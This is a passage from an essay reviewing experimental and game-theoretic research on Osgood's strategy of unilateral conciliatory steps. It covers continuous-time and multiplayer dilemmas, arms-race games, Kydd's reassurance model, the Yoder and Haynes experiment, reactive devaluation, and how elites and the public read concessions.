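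A forgiving player leaves some gains to the other side, and a tougher player might try to take them. Theorists showed in 2012 that a player can set his chances of cooperating after each outcome so that he always receives a larger share of the gains than his opponent, who still earns the most by cooperating fully. In 2014 the biologists Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched people with programs that were either extortionate in this sense or generous. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even though they lost money by refusing. Generosity is therefore the better policy for a player who wants to earn more, though one who mainly wants to outscore his opponent might still choose extortion.

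### How fast each side can respond

In most of these games, a player who defects keeps his gain until the round is over. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a 60-second game. Each could see the other's current choice, and their earnings built up continuously. In most versions of the game, the median pair spent about 90 per cent of the time in mutual cooperation. Pairs who could change their choice only eight times a minute cooperated less than half as much, and pairs who chose once per game almost never cooperated. In later sessions, which divided the minute into between two and 60 steps, cooperation rose steadily as the steps became shorter.

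The payoffs explain much of this. In the hardest version, players earned at a rate of 10 for mutual cooperation and 8 for mutual defection, and a player who defected alone earned 18 while the other earned nothing. If the other player takes *τ* seconds to respond to a defection and then defects until the end, a player who defects with *T* seconds left gains 8 for each of the first *τ* seconds and loses 2 for each second after that, compared with mutual cooperation. The total is 10*τ* − 2*T*, so defecting pays only when less than 5*τ* seconds remain. If the other player responds within a second, defecting pays only in the last five seconds of the game. If he can respond only every 7.5 seconds, it pays in the last 37.5 seconds, more than half of the game.

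Quick responses also reduce how much a player can lose by cooperating first. The computer chose each player's starting position at random, so in three games out of four at least one player began by defecting. Pairs could reach such high rates of cooperation only if somebody switched to cooperating within the first few seconds. Deutsch's players, who had to risk a whole round, seldom switched after mutual defection.

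A government cannot respond in a second, but it can choose steps that it could reverse quickly and that the other side could soon confirm. The loss from an unanswered concession depends on both its size and how long it lasts. Osgood limited the size of each step, and these results suggest also limiting how long the initiator is exposed. That is hard to reconcile with his advice to continue for a considerable period, unless the initiator replaces unanswered steps with new ones instead of adding to them.

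### More than two players

Osgood designed his proposal for a conflict between two powers. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also tested larger groups. They had 142 people in Düsseldorf play 21 games, each lasting a minute on average, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Players could change their choices at any moment. In earlier experiments, larger groups had often faced a stronger temptation to defect as well, but Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection, defecting alone and cooperating alone the same for every group size.

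Among subjects who could only cooperate or defect, average cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups did not, and they rarely reached full cooperation.

Larger groups find it harder to cooperate because each extra player might defect. The table applies a formula from their paper to Deutsch's payoffs. The formula assumes that every other player is one of two types: those who cooperate until somebody defects, and those who always defect. It gives the lowest probability of the first type that makes it worthwhile to open with cooperation.

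| Chance of another round | Two players | Four players | Nine players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 17% | 52% |

In a long game between two players, it is reasonable to open with cooperation on very little trust. With nine players, the initiator must think each of the others more likely than not to cooperate, even if the game lasts 100 rounds on average. This assumes that one defector ends cooperation for everyone, which is harsh, because real groups might tolerate one defector or punish only him. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's subjects could not punish only the defectors, since they saw how many players had defected but not which ones. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also report that other experimenters improved coordination in groups by letting the players communicate, as Osgood's announcements would.

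### Starting small

Half of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's subjects could choose any level of cooperation with a slider, so a cautious player could start at 10 per cent and go higher if the others followed.

They hardly ever did this. They cooperated much less than the subjects who could only cooperate or defect, with a regression-estimated gap of about 25 percentage points for a pair playing the basic payoffs in the middle of a session. Too few players were willing to raise their level first and wait for the others. Martínez-Martínez and Normann conclude that intermediate levels escalated conflict, and they cite three earlier experiments with similar but weaker results.

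This is a serious finding against graduation, but it has some limits. The games were short, the groups changed after each one, and players could not explain what a small step meant. A player who saw another's slider at 20 per cent could not tell whether the other was making a cautious offer or cheating on most of the bargain. Pilisuk's students, who could also take small steps, kept the same partner throughout, and many of their pairs ended in steady cooperation.

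Deutsch's group had seen something similar in the 1960s. In one variant of their prisoner's dilemma, each player could multiply either his own payoffs or the other's by any number from 1 to 10, and some pairs saw each other's choice of multiple. Deutsch had hoped these pairs would start with low stakes and raise them as trust grew. They did choose larger multiples and cooperate slightly more than the other pairs, but they did not use the multiples to build trust step by step, and Deutsch thought they lacked the skill to do so.

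Raising the stakes gradually has worked better when the experimenter set the schedule. In 2006 James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, and varied how much of a fixed total was at stake each time. People cooperated most when the first game was small and most of the money came in the second. Maoliang Ye and colleagues later studied groups whose members all had to contribute for a project to succeed. Groups whose required contribution rose gradually were better at reaching a high level than groups that started at that level or jumped to it from a low one. In that game nobody gains by holding back while the others contribute, so it resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma.

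Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) let players choose whether to trust a little before trusting fully, in a game where one person decides whether to trust another with money. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that some of the players who had this option used it. Starting small clearly helped under some conditions and made little difference under others.

A likely reason for the mixed results is that a schedule set by the experimenter is common knowledge. Both players know that larger stakes are coming and that a small first step does not mean the other player is holding back. When a player has to invent the schedule, the partner sees only a small step and cannot tell whether larger ones will follow. The first player could make this clear by announcing the whole sequence in advance, but these experiments did not test that.

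A simple example shows a weakness in even a well-understood schedule. Suppose two players play Deutsch's game twice, with the original payoffs in the first round and nine times those payoffs in the second. The initiator cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's first-round move in the second.

| Other player's moves | Initiator's total | Other player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Defects twice | −110 | −70 |
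| Cooperates, then defects | −170 | +190 |
| Cooperates twice | +100 | +100 |

If both players had defected throughout, each would have lost 100 points. Starting small protects the initiator against a greedy opponent, who costs him only 10 points more than that. A patient opponent, who cooperates while the stakes are low and defects when they are high, costs him 70 more. The initiator therefore learns little from a small first step about an opponent who looks ahead. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later built a formal model of how large a step must be to reveal intentions. In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, starting small could work because enough people were willing to cooperate even in the last game.

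Adding another large round gives the patient opponent a reason to delay defecting. If a third round also has a multiple of 9, he earns 100 points by defecting from the second round on and 280 by waiting until the third. Steps that grow and then stay large are therefore safer than steps that build up to a single large concession, because the other side still has something to lose by defecting.

### Falling behind in a paid arms race

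Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, designed a game in which restraint is risky. Students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 12 rounds, each earning between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 a round from lotteries. In each round, a player could spend AU$1 on a weapon, which the instructions called a token, and could pay AU$1.50 to "deactivate" the other player. If the attacker had more weapons, the other player lost all his earnings so far and 90 per cent of those to come, and could not strike back. If they had equal numbers, this happened to both players, and if the attacker had fewer, it happened only to him.

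A striker gained no money, so players who cared only about their earnings, and knew this of each other, would never have armed. But 12 of the 29 pairs bought weapons in every round to the end. In the other 17, one player fell behind, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine as soon as the gap appeared. Of the four pairs that stayed peaceful, two had a gap only in the last round and the other two closed theirs.

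Abbink and colleagues attribute most of the strikes to fear, which Osgood also thought drove the arms race. But they also show that when one side holds back, a fearful opponent may strike to remove the threat permanently instead of relaxing. Osgood's first rule was that a side making concessions must keep its ability to retaliate. The game did not allow this, because a player who skipped one purchase lost his whole deterrent, whereas a nuclear power can forgo a new missile and still retaliate. The results support that rule but are a poor test of his others, particularly since the players could not announce or explain anything.

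In another version, neither player could see how many weapons the other had. Only three of 29 pairs ended in a strike, although one player fell behind in 16 pairs. The players spent about as much on weapons as before. Osgood wanted every step to be verifiable so that the other side would believe it, but in this game secrecy kept the weaker player safe. A real initiator needs to show that he has cut something without showing that he has become vulnerable.

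Abbink and colleagues also gave one player a head start of half a weapon, so the two could never be equally armed. The number of pairs with a strike rose to 21 of 30. When they added a chance to bargain over AU$7 in every round, which a strike would end, it fell to seven of 26, but spending on weapons did not fall.

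## Experiments on reassurance when the other side's aims are unknown

Governments, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, have to guess what a rival wants. A later group of experiments recreates this uncertainty by giving players hidden motives. A cooperative move then affects both the other player's earnings and his opinion of the person who made it.

### The security dilemma

Countries that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race, because the weapons one country buys for its own protection make the others less secure, and they respond by arming too. Scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* It describes much the same process as Osgood's spiral of mutual fear.

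Bell and Quek (2025) see a key disagreement among scholars over how far states can ease the security dilemma. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Their opponents think a peaceful state can prove that it is peaceful with a costly signal, an act that would set back a hostile state more than a peaceful one. For example, a peaceful state that cuts its offensive forces gives up little that it wants, while an expansionist state would give up its chance to expand.

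Offensive realists reply that signals of reassurance hardly ever work. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the objection as a "Goldilocks problem": even a peaceful state will not risk a dangerous concession, while a hostile state will also make a safe one to lull the other side. Osgood's small steps face the same difficulty.

### Kydd's two rounds

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out mathematically when a step of the right size exists. He found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the model in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes built their experiment on it.

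Two players play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, as in the stag hunt. A hostile player prefers to exploit, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows his own type but not the other's. He knows only the probability that the other is benign, called his prior trust, and revises it after seeing the other's first move. The stakes are the size of the first-round payoffs relative to the second-round payoffs, so stakes of 0.2 mean that the first-round payoffs are a fifth as large.

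The table gives a player's own earnings in the second round of the experiment.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player cooperates** | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Benign player defects** | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| **Hostile player cooperates** | $0.67 | $0 |
| **Hostile player defects** | $1.00 | $0.33 |

A hostile player earns a third of a dollar more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. A benign player earns a third of a dollar more by cooperating if the other cooperates, and a third of a dollar less if the other defects. A benign player should therefore cooperate in the second round only if he thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate. Since hostile players always defect in that round, his trust that the other is benign has to exceed one half.

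Suppose that players take first-round cooperation as proof of a benign type. A player who cooperates in the first round then persuades a benign partner to cooperate in the second, which raises his own second-round earnings from $0.33 to $1. Both types gain the same two-thirds of a dollar, the benign player through mutual cooperation and the hostile one through exploitation. The gain occurs only if the partner is benign, so with prior trust *t* it averages 2*t*/3.

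A benign player expects to lose less by cooperating on the first move than a hostile player does. With stakes *α*, a hostile player loses *α*/3 for certain. A benign player gains *α*/3 if his partner is benign and loses *α*/3 if he isn't, for an average loss of (1 − 2*t*)*α*/3. Hostile players will pretend to be benign as long as *α* is below 2*t*, and benign players will cooperate as long as *α* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The second limit is always higher, and when *α* is between the two, only benign players cooperate.

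If prior trust is one-third and the stakes are $1, for example, cooperating first earns either type of player an average of 22 cents in the second round, but it costs a hostile player 33 cents and a benign player 11 cents.

| Prior trust | Stakes at which hostile players also cooperate, at least sometimes | Stakes at which only benign players cooperate | Stakes at which nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
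| 1/10 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| 1/3 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 2 | above 2 |
| 1/2 | below 1 | 1 or more | none |
| 2/3 | below 1.33 | 1.33 or more | none |

The second column covers two cases. If prior trust is above one half, benign players will cooperate in the second round even if they have learned nothing from the first, so every hostile player cooperates first and then exploits them. If prior trust is below one half, it cannot be an equilibrium for every hostile player to cooperate first. Cooperation would then carry no information, benign players would defect in the second round, and hostile players would gain nothing by pretending. Hostile players therefore pretend only part of the time.

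Kydd concluded from results like these that benign states can always reassure each other by starting with smaller stakes, however little they trust each other at first. The table also shows that they have little room for error. At prior trust of one in ten, stakes of 0.15 are too small to reveal anything and stakes of 0.3 are too risky. A government would have to estimate quite precisely how much the other side trusts it and what the first step is worth.

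The model has one more equilibrium, in which everyone defects in both rounds, and it exists at every level of trust and stakes. If a benign player expects the other to defect, he does best to defect too. Kydd set this equilibrium aside because he thought it unrealistic that trusting players would settle on it when they could both earn more by cooperating.

### How far one move should change a belief

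Real players do not divide as neatly as those in the table, so a cooperative move usually shifts trust without establishing whether the other side is benign. The size of the shift depends on how much more often benign players make the move than hostile ones do. The rates in the next table are invented, and prior trust is one-third throughout.

| Stakes | Benign players who cooperate | Hostile players who cooperate | Trust after cooperation | Trust after defection | Chance that two benign players both cooperate |
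|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 64% |
| High | 20% | 2% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 4% |

In the intermediate row, a group of 300 players would include 100 benign and 200 hostile ones. Eighty of the benign players and 40 of the hostile ones cooperate, so 80 of the 120 cooperators are benign and trust rises to two-thirds. At low stakes, 120 hostile players cooperate along with the 80 benign ones, which leaves trust at 0.4, below the one half needed to persuade a benign player to cooperate in the second round. A cooperative gesture at high stakes would persuade him, but two benign players almost never both make one.

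For the move to raise trust from one-third to above one-half, benign players must make it more than twice as often as hostile ones. If trust starts at one-tenth, they must make it more than nine times as often.

A series of weak signals could in principle build as much trust as one strong signal, which is roughly what Osgood hoped for. Three steps, each as weak a signal as the low-stakes move, would raise trust from 0.33 to 0.54 if a hostile player decided independently at each step whether to pretend. But a hostile player who is biding his time will keep cooperating, so his second and third steps will reveal almost nothing beyond the first.

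The threshold of one half also assumes that every benign partner cooperates in the second round. If trust is two-thirds but a quarter of benign partners defect out of fear, the chance of meeting cooperation falls to one half. Doubt about whether a benign partner will dare to cooperate therefore has the same effect as doubt about the partner's intentions.

### What Yoder and Haynes did

Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions, subjects played 24 to 43 games, for a total of 8,046 observations. The experimenters paired subjects at random for every game and told them their own type and the chance that the other player was benign (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). First-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

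After the first round, each player saw the other's move and guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Players also stated how confident they were, from 50 to 100 per cent. The experiment therefore recorded players' beliefs as well as their moves, which few of the earlier experiments attempted. This makes it possible to measure separately how often benign players sent a signal and how far others believed it, which counting cooperative moves cannot do.

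Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the conditions favorable to cooperation for two reasons. A theory that fails under the best conditions is probably wrong, and in preliminary trials, which used only the lowest level of trust, subjects had cooperated far less than the model predicted. The model predicts that benign players will cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that in 14 of them every benign pair will cooperate in the second round.

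### How the players behaved

The signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. Benign players cooperated at a roughly constant rate in the first round when stakes were 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and less often at higher stakes. Hostile players cooperated much less often when stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4. The difference between the two types was largest at intermediate stakes.

Of the cooperative signals sent at the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If the two types were about equally common overall, benign players cooperated less than 1.5 times as often as hostile ones at the lowest stakes, which is too small a ratio to raise a benign player's trust from one-third to one-half. At the highest stakes they cooperated more than five times as often, which is more than enough.

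The higher the stakes, the more a cooperative move raised subjects' stated trust, and the more likely benign players were to cooperate in the second round after both players had cooperated in the first.

Mutual cooperation in the second round was most common at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts. Averaged over the three levels of prior trust, it peaked among benign pairs at just over 40 per cent when stakes were 0.6, and was markedly lower at 0.2 and 2. This pattern was statistically significant at low and high prior trust, but not at the middle level.

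Subjects cooperated much less than the model predicted. Even with high prior trust, the highest cooperation rate among benign pairs was 54 per cent, at stakes of 1, where the model predicts 100 per cent. With low prior trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at stakes between 0.4 and 1.

Yoder and Haynes describe these failures as tragic conflict between benign actors, but they count a pair as failing if even one player defected. If the two players chose independently, a joint cooperation rate of 54 per cent would mean that each cooperated about 73 per cent of the time. The corresponding individual rates under low trust would be roughly 45 to 63 per cent. Most benign players in the best conditions were therefore willing to cooperate, but a minority who defect can prevent mutual cooperation in nearly half of all pairs.

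### Two readings of the shortfall

A follower of Kydd would say the main result is that costly signals separated the types and that people understood them. The poor results at low prior trust are also consistent with the mathematics, because the range of stakes at which only benign players cooperate narrows as trust falls, so players who make mistakes will miss it more often. Yoder and Haynes accept this point but reject Kydd's broader conclusion that reassurance is feasible whatever the initial level of trust.

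An offensive realist would point to the benign players who defected even when cooperating earned more on average. Yoder and Haynes used subjects' actual behaviour to calculate which conditions made first-round cooperation worthwhile, and found that benign players still defected 43.4 per cent of the time in those conditions. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

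The defectors were also more pessimistic. After seeing the other player cooperate, subjects who had defected raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for those who had cooperated. Defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that a substantial portion of subjects made the worst-case assumptions that offensive realists attribute to states.

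They do not think this vindicates offensive realism as a theory of rational states. Some people were more pessimistic than others although everyone faced the same incentives, so pessimism seems to be a trait of some decision-makers rather than something the international system forces on all of them. If so, the same concession may succeed with one government and fail with its successor.

The evidence for worst-case thinking has other possible explanations. Careless subjects would defect more often, revise their beliefs less and guess less accurately, which is the pattern Yoder and Haynes found. They reply that subjects' feedback suggested they understood the game, and that behavior changed little over a session. This makes confusion and fatigue less likely but does not rule them out. Some subjects with benign payoffs may also have wanted to beat the other player, as Keiffer and Deutsch thought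 many players do. A benign player who defects against a cooperator gives up 33 cents but finishes 67 cents ahead of the other player. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that money corresponds only imperfectly to what subjects value and that risk aversion may have contributed.

Yoder and Haynes argue that using students as subjects affects their two findings differently. If policymakers are more rational than students, the signals should work at least as well for them, but the shortfall in cooperation might shrink. They still hold that optimists must now show that the shortfall does not extend to governments. This is debatable, because reassurance was harder in the experiment than in diplomacy in some ways and easier in others. The players could not state their intentions, whereas Lindskold's conciliatory opponents could. They also moved simultaneously, so nobody could respond to a gesture until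 the second round. But they knew the exact probability that the other player was benign, and they saw every move immediately and without error.

The experimenters also chose the stakes, whereas Osgood's initiator has to choose the size of his own first step. The results therefore show how people respond to a step of a given size, but not whether they can find the right size. The experiments on rising stakes without hidden types suggest that players are bad at choosing it.

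### Signals that only a liar pays for

In Kydd's model, an honest player also takes a risk when he cooperates first, and fear of this risk kept many benign subjects from signaling. A better signal would mean a large loss for a dishonest sender and none for an honest one.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that credible signals are common when states want to look tough but rare when they want to look peaceful. A government that means to fight loses little by threatening to, while one that wants to show peaceful intent usually has to give up some of its security. Because peaceful states hesitate to do that, a state that only pretends to be peaceful does not stand out when it also holds back.

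A public promise of restraint may reassure a rival because a leader who makes one and then escalates may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss a Type II audience cost, to distinguish it from the penalty for failing to carry out a threat. A leader who keeps the promise avoids this loss. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, tested this form of reassurance in a 2017 experiment, which Yoder and Haynes describe as a rare exception to the lack of systematic tests. Quek found that people do punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. However, a rival will be reassured only if it knows about the penalty and believes that it would be large enough to matter.

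Another of Quek's studies, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), gives some reason to doubt this. It used three controlled experiments to examine sinking costs, which means incurring costs that cannot be recovered whatever happens later. Quek reported gaps between senders and receivers, and such gaps would weaken any signal that depends on the receiver working out what it cost. In Yoder and Haynes's game, the receiver could see the exact cost, and many subjects still responded too little. Outside the laboratory, a rival has to estimate what a concession costs a government whose budget and politics it understands poorly.

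Reassurance can also help the other side make a concession of its own. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, identifies it as one of three ways to help an opponent back down after publicly committing not to.

### When cooperation conceals intentions

Tit-for-tat drew a good deal of cooperation in the experiments of the 1960s. *Trust, cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* uses a formal model to show a drawback of this success when a player doesn't know the other's aims. Strict reciprocity gives hostile players a strong incentive to cooperate, so it is harder to infer their aims from their cooperation. A player who reciprocates less strictly learns more but loses the short-term cooperation of hostile players.

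Under the invented rates above, strict reciprocity could move hostile players from the intermediate row toward the low-stakes row, where trust after a cooperative move is only 0.4. Which policy is better depends on the initiator's aim. Strict reciprocity serves him if he needs the other side to behave well for the next few years, even if he learns nothing, but he could be badly misled if he plans to disarm further based on what he has learned. Most of the older experiments measured only short-term cooperation.

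Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* models groups whose members remember the last encounter imperfectly. Costly reassurance is again useful only when its cost is neither very low nor very high, and hostile groups imitate it often enough that it is only just persuasive. Reassurance makes conflict less likely to begin but can prolong a stalemate once violence has started. Its effect on whether conflict begins is more relevant to Osgood's proposal, which concerned a cold war.

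Yoder adds two difficulties that Kydd's model leaves out, the first of which is a shift in power. A rising state may cooperate now because others can still punish it, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how it will behave when they cannot. In Kydd's terms, such a state has more to gain in the second round. If it is hostile, it becomes willing to take a first step that it would have refused when power was stable, and so it no longer reveals its aims. With the payoffs above and prior trust of one-third, stakes of 1 separate the types. If the second round becomes three times as valuable, the stakes of the same step relative to that round fall to a third, and hostile players begin to take it too.

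The other difficulty is that the sender may care little about what it concedes. A hostile state has reason to present its cooperative acts as evidence of its aims on the issues that matter to the receiver, and to explain away its aggressive acts as concerning minor issues. Osgood advised varying the type and location of the steps. This could help, since a state that yields on many issues is less likely to be yielding only on those it does not value, but neither he nor the later experimenters tested the idea in this form.

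In a second experiment, Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance*, studied issues on which neither side knows what the other would regard as cooperative. Their results broadly support the theoretical claim that reassurance is easier in this case, probably because a hostile state cannot fake agreement without knowing what the other side wants, so its behavior reflects its real preferences.

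This supports Osgood's rule of inviting a reply without dictating its form, for a reason he did not give. A hostile government could imitate the gesture specified in a precise demand, but if it has to choose its own reply, the choice reveals something about its aims. The benefit is smaller when each side already knows what the other wants, as rivals who have argued for years about missile numbers usually do.

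## How leaders, groups and the public read concessions

Yoder and Haynes's subjects were students who played alone against strangers they had no reason to dislike. When a government receives a concession, officials who have studied the rival for years argue about what it means, and many of the government's voters already regard the rival as an enemy. To find out whether these differences matter, researchers have attributed the same proposal to different sources, had different kinds of people play the same game, and compared teams with individuals.

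### The same plan from a friend or an enemy

In 1988 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed that people value an offer less if an adversary made it, an effect they called reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers, varying only who was said to have proposed it.

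| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or favorable to the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Gorbachev's name lowered approval by 36 points compared with the analysts', while Reagan's raised it by only 10.

The pedestrians may have reasoned sensibly. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, acknowledges that when people cannot judge an offer's value, who supports it is a reasonable clue. If the percentages represent a typical pedestrian's beliefs, the drop from 80 to 44 per cent would be justified if Gorbachev were about five times as likely to propose such a plan when it was bad for the United States as when it was not. That is a strong assumption, because Gorbachev needed American consent.

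People also devalue concessions from domestic opponents. During a dispute at Stanford University over its investments in apartheid South Africa, students thought less of the university's divestment plan after the university announced it than before, even though the plan gave them part of what they had campaigned for.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, studied the question among people living in a violent conflict. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan less favorably if they thought the Palestinians had written it than if they thought their own government had. Israelis had in fact written it, so any suspicion that the Palestinians had hidden an advantage in the text was wrong. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed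 it to the other side.

A third study examined whether people interpret the terms of a plan differently depending on who wrote it. The phrase "security arrangements", for example, might suggest joint patrols if a friend wrote it and permanent checkpoints if an enemy did. If this is the main cause, Osgood's rule that steps should be unambiguous is a good remedy. The rule would do little for people who think that whatever helps the enemy must hurt them.

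These studies mostly concern proposals, which take effect only if the other side agrees. Someone who distrusts a proposal may fear agreeing to a bad bargain, but a unilateral initiative requires no agreement. If a government has already scrapped 50 missiles, its rival doesn't have to worry about hidden terms, though it may still suspect that the missiles were obsolete. The Stanford study is closer to Osgood's case because the university could act alone, and students still devalued its plan.

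Kahn, Liberman and colleagues, in *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses*, found that Jewish-Israeli students' hatred, compassion and guilt were generally associated with how they responded both to a general peace plan and to narrower cooperative projects, the kind Osgood hoped would be easier to accept. The association does not show which came first, but the language of an offer can evidently affect such feelings. *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (2022) found that people felt more hatred and less sympathy when they received a proposal in a lingua franca, a shared language between groups with different native languages, and judged the proposal less favorably as a result. A government that announces its initiatives only in English may therefore make them less welcome.

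### The initiator's own hawks

An initiator also has to persuade its own side. In Maoz and colleagues' second study, Jewish hawks and Israeli Arabs each thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side. Jewish doves did not share the hawks' view.

The other side's response to a concession may also change opinion at home. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read about a concession Israel had offered and a report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. Their opinion of the concession depended on which report they read. If acceptance by an enemy makes a concession look like a giveaway, the friendly reply that Osgood's initiator hopes for could weaken support at home for the next step.

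### Threats that people believe and concessions that they doubt

Osgood hoped the superpowers would copy friendly moves as readily as hostile ones, which assumes that people read both kinds of move in the same way. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) tested this assumption on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw the mobilization of a small part of another state's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

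Kim calls this a negativity bias, though some of it may be sound judgment. A government has few innocent reasons to mobilize troops near a rival, but it may withdraw them to save money or use them elsewhere, and it can send them back later. The public announcements Osgood proposed were meant to rule out such explanations. One small provocation, perhaps by a local commander, could outweigh an initiator's large concession. Kim's respondents judged mobilizations and withdrawals but not a long series of both, so it is uncertain how the two add up over time.

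People also differ in how they read a concession. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They found that the people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, and that the signals drove opinions further apart. The usual theory of costly signals treats the cost as a property of the act, so it predicts that anyone who sees the act should learn roughly the same thing.

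Different starting beliefs alone would not cause this. If benign states make a certain concession twice as often as hostile ones, seeing it should make both doves and hawks more trusting. A dove who thought the rival was 60 per cent likely to be benign should move to 75 per cent, and a hawk who started at 20 per cent should move to 33 per cent. But a hawk who decides that a hostile state would have been just as likely to make the concession has no reason to become more trusting.

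| Observer | Trust at the start | After one concession | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 60% | 75% | 92% |
| Hawk who weighs the evidence | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Hawk who explains it away | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These figures are invented, and counting each concession as separate evidence is generous to the initiator, but they show that Osgood's advice to persist depends on how the hawk interprets concessions. Three steps bring a hawk who weighs the evidence past the one-half that Kydd's benign player needs to cooperate, but no number of steps will persuade a hawk who explains them away. The initiator would have to offer something that hawk could not explain away, or wait for someone else to take office.

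### Students, clerks and diplomats

These results might exaggerate the difficulty if officials read signals more carefully than the public does. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, compares 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also found that many of the gaps in their attitudes come from differences in basic characteristics such as education, rather than from the elites' expertise.

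The public and officials can react to a concession in the same way but start from different attitudes. Suppose a troop withdrawal raises the public's trust in a rival from 30 to 40 per cent and officials' trust from 50 to 60 per cent. A study of the public would correctly measure the 10-point effect on officials, but only the officials would now be above the one-half threshold. Kertzer's comparison supports applying the direction and rough size of an effect found in the public to officials, but an initiator also needs to know how much the officials on the other side trusted it beforehand.

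In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Theorists of rational negotiation would expect someone who cares only about money to accept any positive amount. But the leaders were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and the more experienced among them tended to demand more.

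A diplomat who would rather have nothing than a poor share may well reject a small concession if asked for a large one in return. Osgood told the initiator to let the other side choose its reply, which avoids insulting it with an unequal demand. The ultimatum game does not show how experienced negotiators respond to a concession made without a demand.

If students are a biased sample, it is also unclear whether they cooperate more or less than other people. Earlier experiments on trust and on contributions to a common fund generally found students less cooperative. Bigoni, Camera and Casari, in *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, found the opposite when 80 undergraduates and 80 clerical workers from Purdue University played a prisoner's dilemma with a 95 per cent chance of another round each time. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated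 and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 30 and the other earned 5.

Each person belonged to a group of four, met one of the other three at random in each round, and never knew which. Nobody could build a reputation or make sure a particular partner suffered for defecting. In half the sessions, players could pay 5 points after a round to take 10 from the person they had just met.

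Bigoni and colleagues estimated how many people followed each of 12 strategies. The table combines the ten strategies that begin with cooperation and respond to defection.

| | Students | Clerical workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Without penalties** | | |
| Cooperated in the first round | 73.5% | 63% |
| Always defected | 24% | 37% |
| Always cooperated | 18% | 16% |
| Cooperated until provoked | 59% | 47% |
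| **With penalties** | | |
| Cooperated in the first round | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| Always defected | 8% | 25% |
| Always cooperated | 12% | 26% |
| Cooperated until provoked | 80% | 48% |

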